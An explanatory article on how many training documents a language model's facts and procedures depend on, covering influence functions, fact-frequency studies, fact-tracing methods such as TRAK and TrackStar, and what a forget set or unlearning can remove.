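# How many training documents a language model's facts and skills depend on, and what a forget set can remove

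## What it means for knowledge to depend on few or many documents

A large language model gets its abilities from a corpus of documents, usually many millions of them. Its developers train it to predict each document word by word, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. After training, the model keeps the parameters but not the documents. So anyone who wants a model without some piece of knowledge, perhaps because it is private or dangerous, has to work out which documents the knowledge came from and how many there are.

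In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a 35-billion-parameter Cohere model questions such as what year the Beinecke Library opened and what the slope of the line through (93, 28) and (74, 47) is.

The question about the rare-book library at Yale doesn't contain enough information to work out that it opened in 1963. The model must have been trained on a document that gives or implies the date, and not many web pages do. For the slope question, whose answer is −1, the corpus may well contain no document with those two points. The model needs to subtract 28 from 47, subtract 93 from 74 and divide one result by the other, and textbook pages and code throughout the corpus do the same with other numbers. Removing any one of these documents should make little difference, because the rest show the same method. This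 is only an intuition, though, and intuitions about training have often been wrong.

Answering the library question takes factual knowledge, meaning knowledge of a particular fact that nobody could work out from the question. The slope question calls for procedural knowledge, which is the ability to carry out a method on new inputs. Most real tasks mix the two. A nurse working out a child's dose needs to know the drug's dose in milligrams per kilogram, which is a fact, and then multiply it by the child's weight, which is a procedure. Even the slope question depends on the fact that "slope" means the change in y divided by the change in x. It is therefore safer to distinguish the factual and procedural parts of a task than to classify whole tasks as one or the other.

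### Dependence as a comparison between two models

Even if a training document gives the date the Beinecke opened, the model may have learned the date from one or several other documents. Researchers therefore want a counterfactual. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask how a model's predictions would change if a single training example were absent. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without that example and compare the predictions.

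Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this with small models in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a different random quarter of the documents, so any one document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. Each document's score was the average next-word accuracy on it of the models trained on it, minus the average for the models that weren't. A news item set entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that the models trained on it predicted its words far better than the others did. An article about newly listed stock options scored 0.04. It came from a template, and the collection was full of near-copies with different company names, so the models that had never seen this article had trained on others like it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing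 Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the same definition of counterfactual memorization.

Removing one copy of the stock article changes almost nothing, but removing every copy might change a great deal, so a useful definition of dependence has to apply to sets of documents. An ability depends on a set to the extent that a model trained without the whole set lacks the ability. Dependence is concentrated if removing some small, identifiable set would remove most of the ability. It is diffuse if removing a small set would have little effect, whichever set is chosen.

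How much is "most"? Raw test scores mislead, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test. The captured fraction corrects for this:

$$\text{captured fraction} = \frac{\text{score of full model} - \text{score without the set}}{\text{score of full model} - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose the full model scores 65% on a four-option test and a model trained without the set scores 35%. The set captures (65 − 35) / (65 − 25) = 0.75 of the ability. On a test with free-form answers, where chance is close to zero, the same fall of 30 points would give 30/65, or 0.46. The measure is unreliable when the full model scores barely above chance. If the full model scores 28% on the four-option test, a random change of two points in the other model's score changes the captured fraction by about 0.67.

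Two models also often differ by chance, because they were trained on the documents in a different order or started from different random numbers. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on how language models memorise private data, shows that when a coin flip decides which of two models trains on a given document, comparing that single pair gives an estimate of the document's effect that is right on average but noisy. Training on a smaller corpus may also make a model slightly worse at everything. A careful experimenter therefore removes an equal number of random documents for comparison, as Ruis and colleagues did when they checked their method on small datasets.

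These experiments are expensive. The models of Zhang and colleagues had about 112 million parameters each, and the Cohere model is about 300 times larger. Few laboratories can afford to train a model of that size twice to find out where one answer came from. The expense grows if nobody knows in advance which set of documents to test, because a sample of 5 million documents contains more than 10³¹ different sets of five.

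### Estimating the comparison without retraining

Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made them work on language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The idea is to leave the document in the corpus and change its weight. In ordinary training each of N documents counts for 1/N of the total. Give one document a tiny bit more weight and the best setting of the parameters shifts a little; that shift in turn makes the answer under study a little more or less probable. The influence of the document is the rate at which the answer changes as the weight goes up:

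$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ is the parameters, x is the training document, and f is the quantity to measure, such as the log-probability of the answer "1963". The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The document gradient, ∇L(x, θ), has one entry for every parameter. L is the loss, which is high when the model predicts the document badly, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss, so the extra weight pushes the parameters against the gradient, which is why there is a minus sign.

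H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Its inverse converts the push into a change in the parameters. The parameters move little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would worsen the model's predictions on many other documents, and they move freely in directions where the loss is flat. Koh and Liang describe this term as the "resistance" of the other training points.

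The query gradient, ∇f(θ), measures how sensitive the answer is to each parameter. Multiplying it by the change a document makes to the parameters gives the document's effect on the answer. A document that moves many parameters has no influence on the library question if the answer isn't sensitive to any of them.

A model with a single parameter can illustrate the formula. Its corpus is the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and it learns one number θ that is as close to them as possible, with half the squared distance as the loss. The best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, the Hessian is 1, and f is just θ, so the influence of the 6 is 3. Removing the 6 takes away its weight of 1/4, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 0.75, to 2.25. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted change has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because the formula extrapolates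 linearly from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. With a thousand numbers instead of four, the error from removing one would be close to zero.

For language models, influence is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. An influence of 1 nat means that adding a copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. An influence of 0.2 raises the probability by 22%. Ruis and colleagues also divide each score by the information content of the answer, so that a long worked solution and a one-line fact are on the same scale. If f is the log-probability of the answer, a positive score means that removing the document would make the answer less likely. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) follows the same convention. The signs are reversed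 if f is the loss on the answer.

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates closely matched real retraining on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, but Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the match is poor in modern networks. The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting and that training reached it, and neither holds for a language model. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is also too large to write down, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues say the scores approximate a more local change, in which one starts from the finished model, adjusts the weight of one document, and lets the parameters settle while staying close to where they were. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit. This limitation may affect procedures more than facts, because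 if a model learns a procedure by building new internal machinery, the documents that set off the building could get low scores.

### Four measures that people run together

"This answer depends on few documents" can mean several things, and a study that supports one of them may say nothing about the others.

Influence per document is the raw size of the scores. Grosse and colleagues found that scores above 0.1 nats were rare in their largest model, and no sequence reached 1 nat in the eight queries they plotted. Because the answers contained much more than 1 nat of information, they concluded that many training examples had contributed to each answer.

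The share of total influence held by the top documents is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the total is. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it ignores sequences with negative influence.

Overlap is the extent to which the same documents matter for different questions, such as two slope questions. Ruis and colleagues measure it by correlating the scores of all 5 million documents in their sample between pairs of questions.

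Measuring the captured fraction requires retraining the model and scoring it on a test. It is the only one of the four measures based on an actual removal, so it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to remove knowledge.

Three invented questions show how the measures can give different results. Question A depends on five documents with an influence of 0.2 nats each, question B on 1,000 documents with 0.001 nats each, and question C on five documents with 0.01 nats each. No other documents influence the answers. Each question has four options, and the score is the probability that the model gives to the right one. Without these documents, the model would score 25%, which is chance.

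| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that matter | 5 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Influence per document (nats) | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Total influence (nats) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Share held by the top five | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Score of the full model | 68% | 68% | 26.3% |
| Captured fraction, top five removed | 1.0 | under 0.01 | 1.0 |

A and B have the same total, and the model answers both equally well. Deleting five documents removes the model's knowledge of A but barely affects its knowledge of B. Even deleting 500 documents removes only about 62% of the model's advantage over chance on B.

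Each of C's documents has a twentieth of the influence of one of A's, so the model relies on individual documents much less for C than for A. But this doesn't mean that C draws on a broad base of text, because five documents account for all of the influence on it. Ruis and colleagues report a similar combination of low influence per document and a high share at the top for reasoning questions in the larger of their two models.

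The table does not show overlap because it takes more than one question to see it. Suppose B is a question about slope, and every other slope question depends on the same 1,000 documents. Suppose A is about the year a library opened, and each further library needs five documents of its own. Deleting what the model knows about 200 libraries then also means deleting 1,000 documents. When each fact depends on only a few documents, removing one fact takes few deletions, but removing a whole subject can still take many.

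### When the contributions do not add up

In the table, the influence of a group of documents is the sum of their individual influences. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the linear approximation in the formula, and that actual retraining does not have this property.

The four numbers from before already show this. The 3 equals the mean, so its influence is zero, and removing it alone leaves the mean unchanged. Removing the 6 lowers the mean to 2, and then removing the 3 as well lowers it to 1.5. Summed influence still predicts a mean of 2.25, because the 3 adds nothing to the sum.

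Text can provide more extreme examples. If five near-identical pages give the Beinecke's opening date, the model can probably still learn the date without any one of them, so each looks dispensable when tested alone. If all five are removed, the model loses the date. Heo and colleagues also find mathematically that, for groups of similar examples, adding up the individual scores underestimates the effect of removing the group. The sum can also overestimate the effect. Suppose one document says that the library opened in the same year as another building, and a second document gives the year that building opened. The model needs both documents to answer, so each gets full credit, and the sum counts the same loss twice.

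Summing scores may cause fewer problems in practice than these examples suggest. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared predicted and actual effects for many kinds of groups in real datasets, and found that the two correlated surprisingly well even where the errors were large. The paper's theory doesn't guarantee that this holds for other data. Summed scores seem reasonable for deciding which sets are worth testing, but too inaccurate for stating how much of an ability a set would remove.

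### What a forget set has to do

A forget set is the collection of documents that someone chooses to remove. Developers can filter these documents out of the corpus before training, as researchers have done in several experiments with hazardous text. They can also apply unlearning after training, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on those documents. In both cases the standard of comparison is a model trained without the set, so the captured fraction is also the most that faithful unlearning of that set can remove. If a model trained without the documents can still do the task, so can a model that has perfectly unlearned them.

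The other measures help determine whether anyone can assemble a good forget set. A high share at the top means a short list could be enough. Influence per document affects how easy the list is to find, since an influence of 0.001 nats is hard to tell from noise. Overlap is useful within the unwanted subject, because one set can then cover many questions, but harmful outside it. If the documents behind a dangerous procedure also teach ordinary algebra, deleting them makes the model somewhat worse at algebra.

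Leaving documents out of the forget set affects the two cases differently. A forget set with 800 of question B's 1,000 documents removes most of their influence, provided the contributions roughly add. One with four of question A's five documents looks equally complete, with 80% of the total influence. But if those five are near-copies of one another, the one left out may be enough for the model to keep answering correctly.

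## Counting how often a fact appears in the training text

Instead of retraining the model or estimating influence, researchers can search the corpus for a fact and count the documents in which it appears, which requires less compute. This count is called the fact frequency. If models know common facts much better than rare ones, a single document usually isn't enough to teach a fact, and a forget set for a well-known fact will have to be large.

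### From a question to a document count

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to a question in the training text of language models from 2022. Hundreds of gigabytes of text is too much for anyone to read, so they looked for documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

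They first ran an entity linker over the whole corpus. An entity linker recognises the names of people, places and things and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. For every entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. They then ran the linker on the question and its accepted answers. The most common entity among the answers became the answer entity. If the question named several entities, they kept the one that appeared most often alongside the answer entity in the corpus. Finally, they counted the documents on both entities' lists, which they called the relevant documents. For this question, those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They dropped any question with a count of zero, because the linker had probably made a mistake. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine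 with 128 processor cores.

Accuracy rose steadily with the count. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in documents. Kandpal and colleagues found similar curves for the GPT-Neo models, and for a second set of questions, which people had typed into Google.

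Larger models trained on the same documents were more accurate. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. On rare facts, though, accuracy rose slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend line and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is nearly six million times the size of the largest BLOOM, and their introduction gives a figure a thousand times lower, so the estimate is only a rough indication of how slow the improvement was.

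Models do poorly on questions about obscure things because they fail to recall the facts, not because the questions are harder. When Kandpal and colleagues gave people the relevant Wikipedia text, they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when the right paragraph was in the prompt.

### Retraining without the counted documents

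To test whether the documents were the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each tenfold range of document counts, deleted every relevant document for those questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was significantly worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that originally had few, both models did badly and their scores differed little.

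Deletion may also work for rare facts, because a small drop in accuracy can be a large share of what the model knew. The experiment measured the drop itself, while the captured fraction divides the drop by the model's original accuracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that accuracy falls from 5% to 1% on rare facts and from 60% to 20% on common ones. The drop is only 4 points for the rare facts and 40 for the common ones, but the captured fraction is 0.8 for the rare facts and 0.67 for the common ones.

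The deletion also removed about 30% of C4 to cover a few hundred questions, and much of that text probably had nothing to do with the answers. When Kandpal and colleagues read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 trivia questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something useful but not enough, and 40% contained nothing relevant.

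The second model trained for 30% fewer steps because its corpus was smaller. Kandpal and colleagues did not train a third model with a random 30% of C4 removed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing the relevant documents from the effect of training less. They describe the effect of training less as slight, and it seems unlikely to account for a large drop on common facts. The evidence that removing the relevant documents lowers accuracy is convincing, but the size of that effect is less certain.

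### Frequency in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, whose developers have published its training corpus and many copies of the model saved during training. They asked each copy for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They measured a fact's frequency in a language by counting the documents that contained both names, such as "France" and "Paris", as written in that language.

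In English, the model reached about 80% accuracy after 50,000 training steps, an eighth of the way through the period studied, and improved little afterwards. Over all languages together, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was weak after 10,000 steps, had reached 0.95 by 30,000, and was 0.93 at the end of the period.

That high correlation describes average recall at each level of frequency, and predicting individual facts is much harder. Liu and colleagues looked for the best cut-off in each language, predicting that the model would know every fact above it and none below it. In Arabic the cut-off was 3,485 documents, and it gave the right prediction for 988 of the 1,197 facts (83%). But the model knew only 210 of those facts, so predicting that it knew none of them would have been right for 987. When Liu and colleagues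 left out facts whose names are identical in several languages, the cut-off beat making the same prediction for every fact by about five percentage points in Spanish and by less than two in each of the other eleven languages.

The Arabic cut-off failed because 209 of the 210 known facts were below it. Liu and colleagues think that the model learned most of these facts from English text and carried them over. They found that the model's internal representations of the Arabic and English questions were more alike for the rare facts it got right than for those it got wrong. The facts it got right were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as the continent a country is in, so the model may have guessed some of them correctly. If the model did carry facts over from English, a forget set of Arabic documents could miss almost all the text that lets it answer in Arabic.

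### Checking that the documents contain the answer

Kandpal and colleagues counted many documents that didn't contain the answer. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) added a check for this. They used nanochat, a family of small open models trained on the about 97 million educational web pages in FineWeb-Edu. For each question, they took the top 100 results of a keyword search and kept those containing the exact answer. They then gave a larger language model the 256 words on either side of the answer and asked whether the passage answered the question. For a question about who won a basketball tournament, this step rejected a page that mentioned the winner, South Carolina, in an account of a different game.

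The retrieved pages contained the answer for 73.9% of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, and for 66.2% after the check. For another 10,570 questions, written about Wikipedia passages, the share fell from 78.9% to 70.9%.

A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to 19.6% of the Google questions that passed the check, but to only 0.8% of those that failed it. On the Wikipedia questions, the figures were 11.4% and 1.5%. This fits the idea that a model can't learn a fact without a document that states it, although the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, some of the questions that failed the check would be hard for anyone, such as one about "last year's" basketball champion.

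Among the questions that passed, accuracy was more than twice as high for those with 51 or more confirmed documents as for those with 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such increase, and Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that these models lacked the capacity to memorise. But the same models correctly answered under 1% of the Google questions from memory and under 3% even with the answer passage in the prompt, so they may have been too weak at answering questions for any effect of frequency to be visible.

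*NanoKnow* checked only the first 100 search results, so a fact in its top group could have been in 51 documents or in 50,000. Its counts are therefore too low for common facts, while those of Kandpal and colleagues are too high. Accuracy rises with frequency under both methods, so neither kind of counting error is likely to have produced the pattern.

### Number frequency and arithmetic

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, multiplied much more accurately when the first number was common in its training corpus. This suggests that procedures aren't entirely separate from particular documents. The researchers asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often each first number appeared in the corpus. The model was more than 20 points more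 accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

They summarised the effect as a gap, the accuracy on the most common tenth of cases minus the accuracy on the least common tenth. The results in the table are for prompts with eight worked examples. For the conversions, frequency means how often the number appeared within five words of the unit.

| Task | Accuracy | Gap between common and rare |
|---|---|---|
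| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Addition, with "#" in place of "plus" | 19.8% | 31.0 points |
| Converting years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Converting decades to years | 99.6% | 0.0 points |

The two addition rows use the same numbers and have the same answers, but in the second the model has to infer what "#" means from the examples, and the gap nearly doubles. Number frequency seems to matter more when the method is unclear. With two examples instead of eight, the gap was 38.8 points for converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number.

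Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and the gap has other possible explanations. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply by. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) cites research showing that accuracy also depends on how a model splits numbers into pieces before processing them. The multiplication gap rises to 86.0 points when frequency is measured by how often the first number appears near the correct answer, so part of the gap may come from memorised answers. A model that has memorised "7 × 8 = 56" is using something close to factual knowledge to do a procedural task.

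Arithmetic would still be hard to remove, because even the rare numbers in these tests appear in the corpus on the order of millions of times. Deleting every document that contains 23 would remove a large part of the corpus without removing the method for multiplying by 24.

More recent models may no longer show the effect on simple addition. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B got every addition problem right, and OLMo 2 7B got 99% right. Even if all of OLMo 2's mistakes had involved the rarest tenth of the numbers, the accuracy gap between rare and common numbers would have been only about 10 points. *Modular Arithmetic* studied how models add and didn't measure number frequency, so it isn't a replication, and near-perfect addition is weak evidence about multiplication.

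### Comparing trivia, translation and reasoning

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared several kinds of task in the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. To count relevant text for more than just names, they paired short phrases from each task's questions with phrases of similar meaning from the answers, then counted the documents that contained both phrases in a pair. In translation, for example, a pair is a phrase and its counterpart in the other language.

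From these counts they calculated how likely the answer phrase is to accompany the question phrase in the corpus, and compared this with the probability the model gave the answer phrase. They used the term "distributional memorization" for the rank correlation between the two, which is high if the model gives higher probabilities to the answers that accompany the question most often in its training text.

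For trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 and grew with model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it was weaker and shrank as models grew. For translation and for GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the correlation was not statistically significant.

A second result in the same paper complicates this division between facts and procedures. In the larger models, performance on all four tasks improved with the number of relevant phrase pairs in the corpus. More French text can improve translation into and out of French even if the model doesn't copy the most common phrases in that text. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that relevant text helps a model generalise. So a procedure can depend on the amount of relevant text without depending on any particular piece of it.

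The evidence on where reasoning ability comes from is also weak, because Pythia models solve fewer than 5% of the primary-school maths problems in GSM8K. With so few correct answers to analyse, Wang and colleagues scored how closely the model's written reasoning resembled the reference solution.

### Why some facts have to be memorised one at a time

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) helps explain why facts and procedures might differ. Its argument concerns programs that sort examples into classes, such as one that learns to recognise birds from n photographs. The photographs fall into many small groups, such as one species seen from below in flight. A few groups are common, but there is a long tail of rare ones, many of which appear in the training set only once.

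If a photograph is the only one from its group and nothing in the other groups helps the program to label it, the program can only memorise the label. This doesn't help if the group is so rare that it will never come up again. But some of the groups seen once each make up about 1/n of all photographs, where n is the number of training examples, and together these groups are common enough to matter. The program can't tell them from the rarer groups by looking at one photograph, so the best policy is to memorise all the labels. In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and a program that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

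The opening date of the Beinecke Library is like one of these photographs, while a slope problem is more like a photograph from a common group. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies similar reasoning to "arbitrary facts", its term for facts with no short pattern behind them. It defines a singleton rate based on the prompts that appear exactly once in the training data. This draws on Alan Turing's method of using the things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

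Feldman's result describes what an ideal learner has to do, and language models often fall short of it. The largest BLOOM model missed about three quarters of the questions with around 10 relevant training documents. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, also warns that it is unclear how well such theory applies to more typical datasets. The line between memorising and generalising isn't sharp either. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle new cases. If so, removing a fact could also harm tasks that use it.

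The argument supports the claim that an arbitrary fact is specific to the documents that state or imply it, but not that there are few such documents.

### Specific without being rare

The effect of a fact's frequency is hard to separate from the effect of fame, because famous people appear in more documents of every kind, including documents about related facts that might help a model guess. Comparing models trained on different text doesn't solve the problem, because the same facts tend to be common in each corpus. Across the five corpora that Kandpal and colleagues searched, the rank correlations between document counts were between 0.87 and 0.97. They did find some evidence that fame isn't the whole explanation. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of the entities no longer predicted accuracy. Researchers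 can avoid the problem by inserting invented facts into a corpus and choosing how many times to repeat each one.

Counts also miss documents. A search for the English names "Dante" and "Florence" misses a page saying that the author of the *Divine Comedy* came from the capital of Tuscany, though the page implies Dante's birthplace. It also misses two pages that each give half of this information, and a biography in Arabic. These misses matter more for a forget set than for an accuracy curve, which can tolerate a good deal of random error.

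Even so, the counts are good enough to cast doubt on the idea that facts depend on a handful of documents. The largest BLOOM model passed 55% accuracy only on questions with around 10,000 relevant documents. If a third of these contained the answer, as in the sample that Kandpal and colleagues read, then facts the model got right slightly more than half the time appeared in more than 3,000 documents each. That would be about 0.003% of the text in a corpus the size of FineWeb-Edu, but still a long list to compile. In Russian, OLMo-7B recalled facts almost perfectly once they appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

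A model might have learned the fact from the first hundred of those documents and gained nothing from the rest. Counting the documents doesn't show whether this happened or whether every document helped. The forget set would still have to include the rest, since the model might learn the fact again from any hundred of them. Facts that appear in the fewest documents are the easiest to delete, but a model is also least likely to know them.

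## Tracing facts to the documents that taught them

Fact tracing means finding the documents that taught a model a particular fact. When researchers measured which documents most affect a model's answer, many of the top ones didn't contain the fact. The more obvious candidates are entailing documents, which state or imply the fact, such as web pages that give 1963 as the year the Beinecke opened.

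### Teaching a model new facts

To test a tracing method, researchers need facts whose sources they already know. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, created such cases by teaching a model new facts. They fine-tuned (further trained) mT5-base, a multilingual language model, on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they express. If the right answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its first prediction afterwards, the model had presumably learned the fact from the sentences that state it. Their benchmark, FTRACE-TREx, treats those sentences as the correct sources.

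They tested TracIn, which compares the gradient of a training sentence with the gradient of the question at several points during training. It is similar to the influence formula but simpler, because it leaves out the Hessian. Another method compared the model's internal representations of the sentence and the question. Their baseline was BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that doesn't use the language model. It scores a text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight.

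Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank. Each question's score is 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence in the method's ranking, and these scores are averaged over all questions. If the first correct sentences for three questions are in positions 1, 2 and 10, the mean is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53.

BM25 scored 0.78, while TracIn reached 0.62 at best, the internal representations 0.64, and the two together 0.68. Even these scores overstate how well the gradient method works, because to save computing time it ranked only a shortlist of a few hundred sentences per question, and the shortlist always included the correct ones.

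Word matching has an advantage on real facts because the question and the correct sentences usually contain the same names. Akyürek and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, FTRACE-Synth, from invented facts about numbered entities with several spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this benchmark, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. The model couldn't have seen the invented facts before, but its original training had included all of Wikipedia, so it may already have partly known many of the real ones. When a model already predicts a sentence well, the gradient is close to zero and TracIn gives the sentence a low score however relevant it is, a problem Akyürek and colleagues call saturation.

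### Removing the answer key

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested the answer key in *TRAK*. Their gradient method, also called TRAK, scored 0.42 on FTRACE-TREx with a smaller mT5 model, well below BM25's 0.77. They then took 50 questions that the fine-tuned model had answered correctly and fine-tuned again without selected texts, averaging the results over eight models. Accuracy fell by 34% when they removed the texts TRAK had ranked highest and by 10% when they removed the texts BM25 had ranked highest. It fell by only 12% when they removed the texts in the answer key, although that should have left no sentence stating any of the facts.

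The model had answered all 50 questions correctly and chance accuracy on this test is close to zero, so these percentages correspond to captured fractions of roughly 0.34, 0.10 and 0.12. None of the three sets accounted for most of the model's performance on the test.

One reason may be that the model combines facts. It could work out which country has the largest pyramid from one sentence saying that the largest pyramid is in Giza and another saying that Giza is in Egypt, but neither sentence would be in the answer key for that question. A model may also learn a pattern of words, and work out that someone from Korea is Korean from a sentence saying that someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Errors in the labels could explain some of the result, though Park and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. Another possible reason is the original training, which the experiment did not change.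 If mT5 had partly learned a fact from Wikipedia before fine-tuning, removing the fine-tuning sentences would not remove what it had already learned.

*TRAK* distinguishes text that supports an answer from text that caused the model to give it. *FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) looks for supporting text. It sorts a corpus into clusters with keywords, picks the clusters whose keywords match the question, and has a large language model judge whether each text in them supports the fact. On a 10,000-text version of FTRACE-TREx, it had an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the right texts and few wrong ones, of 0.72, against 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. On a collection that included contradictory claims, where similar wording is a poor guide, FASTTRACK scored 0.91 and BM25 0.55. But the judge never examines the model under study, so FASTTRACK would return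 the same texts even if that model had never learned the fact.

### How TrackStar scores a passage

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced 5,415 facts through an entire pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the web corpus C4 and ranked all 365 million passages in C4 for each fact. Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage and each question into a list of 65,536 numbers, then compares the lists.

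The method starts with the loss gradient. For a passage, the loss covers every word, but for a question such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", it covers only the answer, "USA".

TrackStar then corrects for differences in gradient size between parameters. Some parameters have large gradients on almost any text and would otherwise dominate every comparison. The training algorithm already keeps an estimate of each parameter's average squared gradient, and TrackStar divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of that estimate.

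A random projection multiplies each passage's gradient by a random matrix, compressing its billions of entries to 65,536. This loses detail but roughly preserves how similar two gradients are. The researchers have to compute each passage's compressed list only once and can then reuse it for any question. The lists for C4 take up 87 terabytes.

TrackStar also applies a correction that uses an approximate Hessian adapted to the task. Many questions share a template, and without this correction, passages that only resemble the template rank too high. TrackStar computes the approximation mostly from the questions' gradients, which reduces the weight of about 1,000 directions that the questions have in common.

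Finally, TrackStar scales every list to length 1. Long passages tend to have large gradients, and without this step they rank high for questions they have nothing to do with. The whole calculation is

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad \text{score}(x,q) = \frac{G(x)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(x)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

where V holds the average squared gradients, P is the random projection, R is the task-specific matrix, x is a passage and q is a question with its answer. On C4, a version with neither R nor the scaling had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.003. Adding the scaling raised it to 0.252, and adding R brought it to 0.338.

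Because of the scaling, the scores are cosine similarities between −1 and 1 instead of influences in nats. They can be used to rank passages, but not to measure how much of the model's knowledge any passage accounts for.

### Stating a fact and moving the prediction

Chang and colleagues graded the rankings in two ways. To see whether the top passages stated the fact, they used the mean reciprocal rank and recall at 10, which is the share of facts with at least one passage in the top ten that entails them. Nobody had labelled the passages in C4, so a second language model judged whether each one entailed the fact. When the researchers checked a sample, they found that this model had misjudged 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

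The tail-patch test checks whether the retrieved passages affected the model. It trains the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. A score of +1% means, for example, a rise from 20% to 21%. The test starts again from the finished model for each passage and averages the scores over the top ten passages for each fact.

They ran the same tests on T-REx, a collection of 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. Its labels show which sentences state each fact. Gecko, in the table, is a search model that matches texts by meaning.

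| Collection and method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| C4, Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| C4, TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
| T-REx, BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% |
| T-REx, TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% |
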